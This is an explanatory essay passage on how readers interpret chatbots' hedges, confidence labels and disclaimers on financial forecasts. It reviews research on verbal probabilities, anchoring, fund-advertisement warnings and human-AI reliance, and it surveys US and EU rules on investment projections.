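Readers also interpret a hedge differently depending on the event it describes. They give the same phrase a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare. They take "possible" to mean a higher chance of deafness than of insomnia, even when the two conditions are equally common. One explanation is that people soften bad news and listeners correct for it. "A crash is possible" might therefore sound more probable than "a new record is possible". A chatbot's hedges come from its training rather than tact, so a user who makes this correction could overestimate the danger.

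Some data on hedges understate this disagreement. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences written by language models. They discarded ratings far from the average for the intended level of confidence, which left 12,762. These are useful for training software to score hedges, but they can't show how much ordinary readers differ.

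### What "likely" means to a model

A model could add to the confusion if it used words like "likely" for different probabilities than people do. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" to mean an 80% chance when a reader takes it to mean about 65%.

The research behind that example first appeared as a preprint. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the probabilities that 17 expressions convey in short English passages. They compared the answers with those from a survey of 123 people. GPT-4's answers differed from people's for 12 of the 17 expressions. The medians were 15 percentage points apart for "likely" and 10 for "probable" and "unlikely". They were the same for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about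 even".

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, found a closer match between models and people. They asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 expressions stood for, repeating each question ten times per model. They compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people.

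The models' average probabilities for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 95.7%, while people's add up to 85%, so the models were about 5 points higher per word on average. A reader who gives a chatbot's "a crash is unlikely" its usual human value will slightly underestimate the chance that the model associates with the phrase.

These two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that models give "likely" a higher number than people do. Tang and colleagues counted any statistically reliable difference, and even a small difference can be reliable if a model's answers hardly vary. They also tested older models, gave the expressions a context, and used a different group of people for comparison. For an individual user, the gap between the average model and the average person probably matters less than the disagreement among people. A gap of 5 or even 15 points is small compared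 with the 20% to 80% range of answers on Kent's board.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, report far larger gaps. In their table, "very likely" has a value of 0.853 for people and 0.355 for GPT-4o, while "likely" has values of 0.655 and 0. They got GPT-4o's values by having software find the numbers that best predicted whether its answers to science questions were right, not by asking it what the phrases meant. A low value may show that GPT-4o used a phrase in answers that were often wrong, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o understands the phrase as a low probability.

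The published values may also exaggerate the differences between phrases. All 11 of GPT-4o's values are multiples of 1/31, rounded to three decimals. This pattern would appear if the original scores had two decimals and covered a range of 0.31, and someone had then stretched that range to run from 0 to 1. In that case, the 0 for "likely" means only that it had the lowest score of the 11 phrases. (This is an inference from the figures.)

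#### Defining a word and using it

A model that defines "likely" as people do may still use it inconsistently. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average. The much smaller GPT-5.4 nano's answers differed by 26.8 points, slightly worse than the 25 points expected from a model that always answers 50.

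Tang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on something closer to forecasting. In one question, they listed the heights of 20 specimens and asked how likely the next one was to be below 99. Twelve of the 20 were below 99, which suggests a chance of about 60%. GPT-4 had to choose from five phrases, ranging from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". It did better than chance on all four measures of consistency, but it was far from fully consistent on most of them. Asking it to reason step by step clearly helped on only one measure.

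These tests also gave the models the number or the data. In an ordinary answer, the model has to form an estimate first, and Liu and Cohan found that models had nearly the same internal confidence whichever hedging phrase they used. So even a user who knows exactly how GPT-5.5 defines "likely" can't infer how confident it was when it wrote that a recession was likely.

Chatbots also pass on other people's hedges, as when Claude repeated an advisory firm's guess about the AI bubble. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, found that whether a statement was true affected how models interpreted a speaker's hedge much more than it affected how people did. A forecast can't be checked yet, but how likely a model rates the event might have a similar effect. A model that rates a crash as likely might turn an analyst's "possible"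 into something stronger.

### Longer answers inspire more confidence

Readers judge the whole answer, and the hedge is only a small part of it. To measure what people infer from the rest, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 Americans answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, each with an explanation. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's internal confidence, which the researchers measured from token probabilities.

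The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On multiple-choice questions, they also tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure" than in those that began with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People were least confident in a third version, which gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, with a median of nine words.

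In this experiment, long explanations did not help readers spot errors, so they did not justify more confidence on that basis. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data favoured no real difference between the two.

Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings of explanations where it did, such as "I am not sure" when internal confidence was low. In those ratings, people's confidence followed accuracy more closely. This was a simulation from existing ratings, so no participant used a chatbot whose hedges were consistently informative.

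The questions in these experiments already had answers, and the models are old. Length may still matter for forecasts, because an answer about a market crash can easily run to several paragraphs of scenarios, valuations and historical parallels. Those paragraphs could make the predicted date more convincing without making it more accurate.

### Percentages, labels and warnings

Readers can disagree about what a percentage measures, even though it seems less vague than words. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed eight chatbot users answers marked with confidence levels such as "85%". Some took the percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need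 to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

Many people also misread weather forecasts, even though they see them every day. In a study published in 2005, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. New York was the only city where most people chose the standard meaning, which is that it rains on three out of ten days with such a forecast. In the European cities, the most common interpretation was that it would rain for 30% of the time.

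A confidence score on a forecast is even more ambiguous. Suppose a chatbot writes, "There is a 40% chance of a recession next year. Confidence: 85%." The 85% could be the chance that 40% is close to the best available estimate, or the share of sources that agree. A hurried reader might take it as the chance of a recession.

Warren and colleagues then tested several indicators on 5,151 American users of AI. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers had no indicator. Others had a label of high or low confidence, a figure of 85% or 30%, source icons, or source icons with wording that expressed confidence or doubt. One low-confidence version included a warning that few sources gave the same instructions and advice to check elsewhere.

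People rated how accurate they thought the answer was on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.77 with high-confidence indicators and 3.62 with low-confidence ones, a difference of about one sixth of a standard deviation. The low-confidence average was still above the middle of the scale. The researchers found no sign that the effect's size depended on the type of indicator.

The ratings might have differed more if each person had been able to compare both levels. In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users, 72% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about financial planning. But asking a chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways they checked its answers.

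Learning whether the answer was right affected participants' trust far more than any indicator had. Trust also fell more, on average, among those who had seen a high-confidence indicator (0.57 points, against 0.41). This fits the research on human speakers that Ulmer and colleagues review, in which confident people are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong. Readers of a forecast may have to wait months or years to learn whether it was right.

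### Do people dislike uncertain advice?

Companies might avoid ranges and probabilities if they believe users want certainty. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested this belief about human advisers in 11 studies, published in 2018, with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice, forecast uncertain events, and then rated the advice or chose between advisers.

Participants in Gaertig and Simmons's studies thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a probability, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. Gaertig and Simmons conclude that advisers benefit from speaking with confidence, but not from false certainty. An adviser can be confident without claiming certainty by saying firmly that there is a 60% chance.

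Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found a related pattern in 2020 for facts such as unemployment and migration figures. Adding a numerical range lowered people's trust in the figure only slightly, while a verbal warning that the true figure might be higher or lower reduced it more.

Adding numbers can also reduce misunderstandings of words. In a 2014 study across 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues asked people to interpret statements by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses phrases such as "very likely" for defined probability ranges. Readers generally took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the panel's meaning.

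Together these studies provide good support for giving people ranges and probabilities, but not for the usual chatbot answer of a single figure with a general disclaimer. A disclaimer like "Nobody can know" is closer to "I am not sure" than to a range, and readers can't tell from it how far off the figure could be.

### The pull of a specific figure

A number can affect people's estimates even when they know it is meaningless. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune that always stopped at 10 or 65, then estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Psychologists use the term anchoring for this pull towards a number people have already seen. Timothy Wilson and colleagues found in 1996 that it persisted even when they warned people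 about it.

It can be sensible for readers to move their estimates towards a forecast, since it isn't a random number. If a chatbot's price forecasts are usually close, a reader should give them a lot of weight. Anchoring becomes a problem when the forecast is little better than a guess and the reader's estimate moves towards it anyway. The wheel experiments suggest that a disclaimer may not prevent this.

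Precise figures influence people's estimates more than round ones do. In 2008, Chris Janiszewski and Dan Uy gave people the retail price of a television and asked them to estimate what it had cost the shop. Estimates stayed closer to the retail price when it was \$4,988 or \$5,012 than when it was \$5,000. In 2014, experiments by Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues found that people take precision as a sign that an adviser is confident. Ulmer and colleagues' linguistic explanation is that speakers use round numbers when they are approximating, so listeners assume that someone who gives an exact number has a reason for it.

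Charles Zhang and Norbert Schwarz found in 2012 that people expected an estimate to be more accurate when it came in finer units, such as 365 days instead of one year. The effect disappeared when people doubted that the source was following the usual norms of conversation, such as being no more exact than the evidence allows. A model may name a month only because it is repeating a rule such as bitcoin's four-year cycle. Readers who assume the model follows those norms will take the month as a sign of evidence the model may not have.

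People also seem to like precise answers for their own sake. In 1995 Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster asked people to choose between two estimates of American federal spending on education, which was \$22.5 billion. Most preferred "\$18 to \$20 billion" to "\$20 to \$40 billion", even though only the second range contains the true figure.

This preference is more reasonable than it looks. The Winkler score adds a range's width to a penalty for missing the true value, so lower scores are better. If both estimates are 90% ranges, the wide one scores 20 and the narrow one 52. If both are 50% ranges, the penalty for a miss is smaller, and the narrow one scores better, at 12 to the wide one's 20. Without a stated probability, nobody can tell which is the better estimate. The preference is still a problem for users, because a chatbot can appeal to it by giving ranges that are too narrow, as most of the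 models in QuantSightBench did.

### One sentence, several readings

Suppose a user asks when bitcoin will stop falling, and a chatbot replies, "Nobody can know, but the low is most likely in October near \$50,000." None of the experiments above tested a dated forecast from a chatbot. They covered human advice, factual questions and the meanings of words, so we can only infer how people would interpret this reply.

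| How a user might read it | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| October has a better than even chance | A tempting reading, since people take "likely" to mean about 65%, but the sentence doesn't support it |
| October is only more likely than any other month | The literal meaning, which could be true with a chance of 15% |
| The low will be within a few thousand dollars of \$50,000 | People read round numbers as approximate, but "near" doesn't say how approximate |
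| The forecast is a guess and can be ignored | Some users will believe this, but the figure may still pull their estimates towards it |
| The warning is a formality and can be ignored | Plausible, since low-confidence indicators barely changed how accurate answers seemed to the participants of Warren and colleagues |
| The chatbot has studied the evidence and is being honest about its limits | Possible, since one of the interviewees took a low-confidence label as a sign of openness |

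A user can combine these readings. Someone might agree that nobody can know, give October roughly a two-in-three chance, and wait until then to buy.

The sentence also predicts both a date and a price, so it is less likely to come true than either prediction alone. Suppose the low has a 25% chance of coming in October and, if it does, a 40% chance of being within \$5,000 of the stated price. The chance that both are right is $0.25\times0.40=10\%$. A user who applies 65% to the whole sentence would overestimate its chance more than sixfold.

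The extra detail may even make the forecast more convincing. In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman described in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. An invasion supplies a reason for the break, and a price target can similarly make a predicted date feel like part of a worked-out scenario.

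A chatbot could avoid most of these misreadings with a sentence such as "There is a 25% chance that the lowest daily close of the next 12 months comes in October, and an 80% chance that that close will be between \$35,000 and \$60,000." These figures are invented, and a model's own figures could be badly calibrated, but readers would at least know what the prediction meant.

Researchers could test the original sentence by showing it to some people with the opening words "Nobody can know" and to others without them, then asking everyone to estimate the chance of a low in October and give an 80% range for the price. If the disclaimer informs readers, those who see it should give October a lower chance and the price a wider range. Repeating the test with \$49,750 in place of \$50,000 would show whether a more exact figure cancels the disclaimer's effect.

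## Do disclaimers and hedges change what people do?

A user can understand a chatbot's warning and still follow the prediction. Someone who reads "Nobody can know, but the low is most likely in October" might notice the warning, trust the date less, and wait until October to buy anyway. Noticing a warning, reporting less trust and relying less on the answer are separate effects, and an experiment that measures only one doesn't show whether the others occurred.

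H. Scott Asay and Jeffrey Hales tested how a disclaimer affects people's trust in an earnings release and their valuation of the company. The valuation is close to a measure of reliance because an investor would use it to decide whether to buy. They gave 241 people a release from an unnamed large company, according to IR Impact's *Legal disclaimers make inaccurate company statements more palatable to investors, finds study* (2018). The results were disappointing, but the managers predicted a recovery. One group's release included a 120-word disclaimer about such predictions. The business publication CFO reports that this group rated the release's reliability at 4.86 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.36 in the group without the disclaimer. Yet both groups lowered their valuations by roughly the same amount.

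### Warnings in fund advertisements

Researchers have for years studied the disclaimer in advertisements for American mutual funds, which pool many people's money to buy shares and bonds. The funds often advertise their past returns, and the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires these advertisements to carry a warning, usually worded "past performance does not guarantee future results". High past returns are a poor guide to future ones, whereas low fees reliably leave investors with more money.

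Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, found the standard warning in fund advertisements "completely ineffective". More than 500 students at two universities took part, according to a Dow Jones report. They saw advertisements for funds with high past returns, then said how likely they were to invest and what return they expected. Those who saw the warning gave much the same answers as those who didn't.

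A stronger warning worked better, but it didn't fully persuade the students to ignore past returns. It told readers not to expect the fund's past performance to continue, and said that strong performance is often a matter of chance. The researchers conceded that their experiment probably overstated the effect of warnings, because students in a study read an advertisement more carefully than someone leafing through a magazine.

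The standard warning may fail because people already know that returns aren't guaranteed. An investor can accept this and still believe that a fund with high past returns will probably do well again. *Fooled by Success* (Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, 2021) reports a similar conclusion from seven experiments. Participants understood the SEC's warning but misapplied it, and they preferred funds with longer runs of rising returns. This preference weakened only when a warning directly contradicted the belief that such runs continue.

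"Nobody can time the market" has the same weakness, because a user can accept it and still think the chatbot's date is a good guess. The equivalent of the stronger warning would be about the date itself, such as "Chatbots' dates for past market lows were no better than a simple rule." A developer would need a record of past forecasts to justify that sentence, and the fund experiments can't show whether it would work in a chat.

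#### Choices with money at stake

Students in the earlier studies only said whether they would invest, so later experiments paid people according to their choices. In *Improved Mutual Fund Investment Choice Architecture*, Newall and Parker asked 1,003 Americans to choose one of four funds with similar strategies. The fund with the highest past return (8% a year) also had the highest fee (2%), and the fund with the lowest past return (2%) had the lowest fee (0.5%). Participants earned a bonus of 10 cents for choosing the cheapest fund and 4 cents for choosing the most expensive.

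Everyone saw a warning, but the wording differed. One version said that fees are the most important factor in a fund's performance. Another described fees as a permanent loss of wealth. A third said that people commonly choose funds by past returns, but that funds with low fees do best in future.

| Warning | Chose the highest past return | Chose the lowest fee |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.1% | 12.3% |
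| Fees as a permanent loss | 38.0% | 14.7% |
| Fees as the most important factor | 32.7% | 17.9% |
| Some people use past performance, but low fees do best | 28.4% | 20.7% |

Even when participants saw the most effective warning, which almost told them the answer, nearly four in five didn't choose the cheapest fund. Every group saw a warning, so the experiment can't show whether the standard wording had any effect.

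Participants in this experiment also had a reason to choose the expensive fund, because it always had the better record and they had only the researchers' word that cheap funds do better. Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton (2021), in *Persistence is futile*, removed this reason in three preregistered experiments with 1,600 people. Each participant chose between a cheap fund and an expensive one 60 times and saw the results each time. Returns were based on historical American stock market returns plus random noise, and the cheap fund won slightly more than half the time.

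Participants kept chasing recent performance. The standard warning didn't help most of them compared with no warning, and it made choices worse among people with low financial literacy. The warning that recommended low fees reliably helped. In one of the experiments, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues tested 596 people who had never invested, and again found no benefit from the standard warning and some benefit from the low-fee warning.

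The standard warning has therefore failed with different participants, with money at stake and with repeated feedback. The successful warnings tell people either that a particular piece of information is useless or what to use instead, which chatbot disclaimers usually don't do. When asked about a market low, a chatbot could say that the date it gives shouldn't affect when the user invests, but it would then have to explain why it gave a date.

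### Hedges that follow errors and hedges that don't

Investment funds all carry the same warning, but a chatbot can hedge some answers and not others, so its hedges could help people choose which answers to rely on.

In a 2024 study, Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but..."), participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. The improvement seemed to come from following fewer wrong answers, although participants still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

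The difference between the two effects could be chance, so that result doesn't prove that the first-person wording works better. But it gives little reason to expect "Nobody can know" to work, since that phrase is impersonal and doesn't mention the answer.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) separated the effect of hedging from the effect of hedging in the right places. The researchers showed 210 people in Britain recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picks it from 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece the model picked. The participants judged each move and said whether they would accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction.

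Each participant saw one of four versions of the exchanges. The first contained the model's original messages, and the second added a description of the piece the model had picked. The other two included the description and added a hedge on some moves. In one of these, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the other, they hedged whenever the model's uncertainty was high, which they measured by separately asking the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one and computing the entropy of its answers.

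Only 36.4% of the moves were right. The last column below combines that figure with the acceptance rates to show how often people made a mistake, either by accepting a wrong move or by not accepting a right one.

| Messages | How confident the model sounded (0–100) | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Mistakes per 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% | 57 |
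| With a description | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% | 44 |
| With a description and hedges on wrong moves | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% | 33 |
| With a description and hedges from the model's uncertainty | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% | 46 |

Some participants saw hedges placed on wrong moves, and others saw hedges triggered by the model's own uncertainty. The model sounded much less confident to both groups, so they noticed the hedges, but only those placed on wrong moves reduced the number of mistakes. Acceptance of the moves with those hedges fell from 59% to 34%. When the model's uncertainty triggered a hedge on a wrong move, acceptance fell from 57% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance.

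Hedges based on the model's uncertainty also appeared on some correct moves, and acceptance of those moves fell from 87% to 49%. Poelitz and colleagues report this drop without a significance test, and it is based on 13 moves. Acceptance rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, for wrong moves that should have carried a hedge but didn't. The rise may be due to chance, but we would expect it if people take a missing hedge as reassurance.

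The model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors in this experiment. Of the hedges it triggered, 69% were on wrong moves, but about 64% of all moves were wrong, so hedging at random would have done nearly as well. The model's confidence separated right moves from wrong ones somewhat over the wider set of recorded moves (an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance), but not on the moves in this experiment (0.50). So the result doesn't show that a model's own uncertainty can never produce useful hedges. If a system's uncertainty matched its errors more closely, its results would fall somewhere between the last two rows of the table.

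Participants said what they would do and never saw the consequences. Not accepting a correct move may also lead to just one extra question, so the last column counts some harmless caution as a mistake.

Nobody knows in advance which forecasts will be wrong, so hedges cannot be placed only on those. The closest equivalent is a hedge whose strength depends on how often similar forecasts have come true. Ordinary chatbot hedges were only weakly related to errors even on factual questions, so their effect on people is more likely to resemble the last row than the third.

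The description helped even without a hedge, because people could compare the piece the model had picked with what they had asked for. Users can't compare a forecast with the outcome yet, but a chatbot can give the reason for its predicted date. A user who reads "October 2026 is one year after the last peak, and past lows came about a year after a peak" can judge how good that reason is.

Even a well-placed hedge doesn't always help people make better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy in which people followed a system less when it displayed low confidence. Their decisions were no better, because the cases that were hard for the system were also hard for them. Similarly, someone who learns that a chatbot's date for a market low is doubtful has no better date to use, but can still benefit by choosing a plan that doesn't depend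 on one.

### A warning on every answer

Suppose a user acts on a share $a$ of a chatbot's answers and can't tell right ones from wrong ones, like the participants who saw only the original puzzle messages. If a share $w$ of the answers is wrong, the share of mistakes is

$$wa+(1-w)(1-a)=(1-w)+(2w-1)a.$$

A warning on every answer doesn't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones, so it can only lower $a$. This reduces mistakes when more than half of the answers are wrong and increases them when fewer than half are. If 64% of answers are wrong ($w=0.64$), as in the puzzle, lowering $a$ from 78% to 50% cuts mistakes from 58% to 50%. If only 20% are wrong ($w=0.2$), the same change raises mistakes from 33% to 50%.

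Mistakes don't all cost the same, of course. If acting on a wrong answer costs $L$ times as much as ignoring a right one, a blanket warning helps whenever

$$w>\frac{1}{1+L}.$$

With $L=4$, a warning helps if more than 20% of the answers are wrong. This is a good reason to put one on every predicted date for a market low, since most such dates are wrong and acting on one can be expensive. It is not a reason to put one on a date that the chatbot could have copied from an official calendar. A developer who puts the same disclaimer on every financial answer lowers reliance on both kinds of date.

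This assumes that the warning lowers $a$ at all, and the fund experiments give reason to doubt it. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, goes further, arguing that AI disclaimers can make people overconfident, but the evidence is weak. Fifty-two people gave 378 ratings of short passages on finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer in one of three positions or with none. They rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average was 3.40 for a bold disclaimer at the end and 3.12 with no disclaimer, so the ratings evidently didn't measure the disclaimer's influence.

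Placement had no significant effect on these ratings either, though with so few participants the survey could have missed a moderate one. A banner above the AI passages scored 3.11 and no disclaimer scored 3.12, a gap too small to support Todkar's suggestion that people overlook familiar banners. The claim about overconfidence comes from written comments, including one from a participant who said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. This reaction is plausible, and one of Warren and colleagues' interviewees had a similar one, but the survey can't show how common it is.

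### What users question in real conversations

A blanket warning might still be useful if it prompted people to check answers themselves. They could then tell some good answers from bad ones, even though both carried the same warning.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined how often users question chatbot answers. Their data were 489,283 pairs of an answer and the user's next message, from conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity between 2023 and 2025. A language model classified the replies. Of the 368,644 replies to an answer that the user could have questioned, 28.7% asked for support ("What is your source?") or disputed the answer, and the rest continued the conversation without doing so.

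Users checked answers slightly more often when the wording expressed uncertainty. After adjusting for topic, length, the chatbot and a few other differences, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high for these hedged answers as for unhedged ones, and the ratio for disputing was 1.04 times as high. Users also checked and disputed answers with disclaimers more often.

These are associations, so the hedges may not have caused the checks. A chatbot may hedge more on difficult questions, and users may question those answers more regardless of the wording. The records also cover only the chat, so a user who compared a forecast with a news site without mentioning it counts as having accepted the forecast. Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" is also not an independent check.

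How often users questioned answers varied greatly between conversations. In a tenth of the conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned at least about 71% of the answers. Conversations that began with a technical problem fell into this group most often (14.0%), followed by those that began with a request for information (12.4%), compared with 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. One likely reason is that users can run code and see it fail within seconds. They can't check a forecast for next year that quickly. The study has no separate category for financial questions.

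The chatbots didn't make their answers easy to check. Software detected appeals to research, reports or experts in about 32% of the answers, but only 1.3% contained a web address. In a small audit, about two thirds of the detections were correct, so the share of answers with a correctly detected appeal may be nearer 21%. Some sources may also have been visible to users but missing from the saved records. Even so, a user who read that "analysts expect" a low in October would often have had to search for those analysts to find out why.

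### Forecasting with an assistant

People can lose by ignoring a chatbot as well as by relying on it too much. Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied this in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, a separate project from the prompt experiments described earlier. They gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant to consult. One group's assistant had instructions to follow the methods of superforecasters, and another's to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

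Both of the stronger assistants made people 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. Excluding one question that produced extreme results, the improvement was 41% with the superforecasting assistant and 29% with the overconfident one.

Deliberately overconfident advice helped, perhaps because an assistant can exaggerate its certainty and still supply relevant facts or a figure of roughly the right size. Either can help people who know little about the subject. Participants also made the final forecast themselves, so they could discount the advice.

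The result doesn't show that overconfidence is harmless. The control group's model was also weaker and avoided predictions altogether, so the groups differed in more than the model's overconfidence. With only six questions, a single one could change the overall result. The experiment also measured the accuracy of forecasts, not decisions such as how much to bet on them. An investor who adopts a model's good forecast and its overconfidence may borrow too much to act on it.

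If a warning had persuaded these participants to ignore their assistants, they would probably have made worse forecasts. But ignoring an assistant's answer about the date of a market low does almost no harm, because even the best forecaster knows little about that in advance.

### What financial rules ask of forecasters

In a 2025 survey of 11,000 retail investors by the broker eToro, 13% said they used tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini to pick or change their investments, and about half said they would consider it. The survey doesn't show how closely users followed the tools' answers.

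An American broker who gave the same answers would face stricter rules. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms, and its Rule 2210, as it stood in 2025, generally bars them from predicting or projecting an investment's performance in communications with the public. Adding "nobody can know" doesn't lift the ban. The rule has exceptions, including one for price targets in research reports, but a target must have a reasonable basis, and the report must explain the valuation method and the risks that could prevent the target from being met.

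The rule binds FINRA's member firms. It covers a chatbot that a brokerage uses to communicate with customers, and FINRA said in 2024 that its rules apply the same way when firms use generative AI. It doesn't cover ChatGPT when a member of the public asks it about bitcoin, because OpenAI isn't a member firm.

A ban on projections avoids the problem that made the fund warnings ineffective. According to Dow Jones, Mercer's two co-authors, who teach law, leaned towards banning performance advertisements altogether. Taha asked why regulators should allow figures at all if a good disclosure makes people disregard them. The same reasoning suggests that a chatbot should leave out a date for a market low instead of giving one and warning against it. This argument is less convincing for forecasts with a good record, because participants in the assisted forecasting experiment did better with an assistant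 that gave numbers.

American law treats companies' predictions about themselves more leniently. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies from some lawsuits over forward-looking statements if they label the statements as forward-looking and add "meaningful cautionary statements" (freewritings.law, 2018). These cautionary statements must name important factors that could make the results differ materially from the prediction, and courts have rejected boilerplate. For example, "Sales will fall short if our largest customer does not renew its contract in March" might meet this standard, while "Nobody can predict the future" would not.

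This protection is for companies with publicly traded securities and those acting for them. It doesn't apply to a general chatbot's forecast of someone else's share price, and even if it did, it wouldn't require the chatbot to add a warning. It still has some appeal as a model for a better disclaimer, because a specific warning has to change with the prediction. Such a warning might still not change what readers do. The 120-word disclaimer in Asay and Hales's experiment concerned the kind of statement this protection covers, and it barely affected valuations.

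In March 2025, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates financial supervision in the European Union, warned investors that publicly available AI tools can give inaccurate or outdated information and that financial regulators neither authorize nor supervise them. It advised people to check several sources and to be wary of promises of high returns. The warning places no duty on the companies that make chatbots, and it doesn't identify which answers to distrust. European investment firms that use AI to serve their clients must still follow the ordinary rules on investment advice.

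In the United States, a general chatbot could in principle fall under the law on investment advisers, which covers people paid to advise others about securities. The Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that this law doesn't cover publishers of impersonal investment newsletters. A chatbot that gives every user the same general answers resembles such a newsletter, but one that asks about a user's savings, debts and retirement date before recommending a fund looks more like an adviser. The 1985 ruling doesn't settle how the law should treat a chatbot that tailors its advice in this way.
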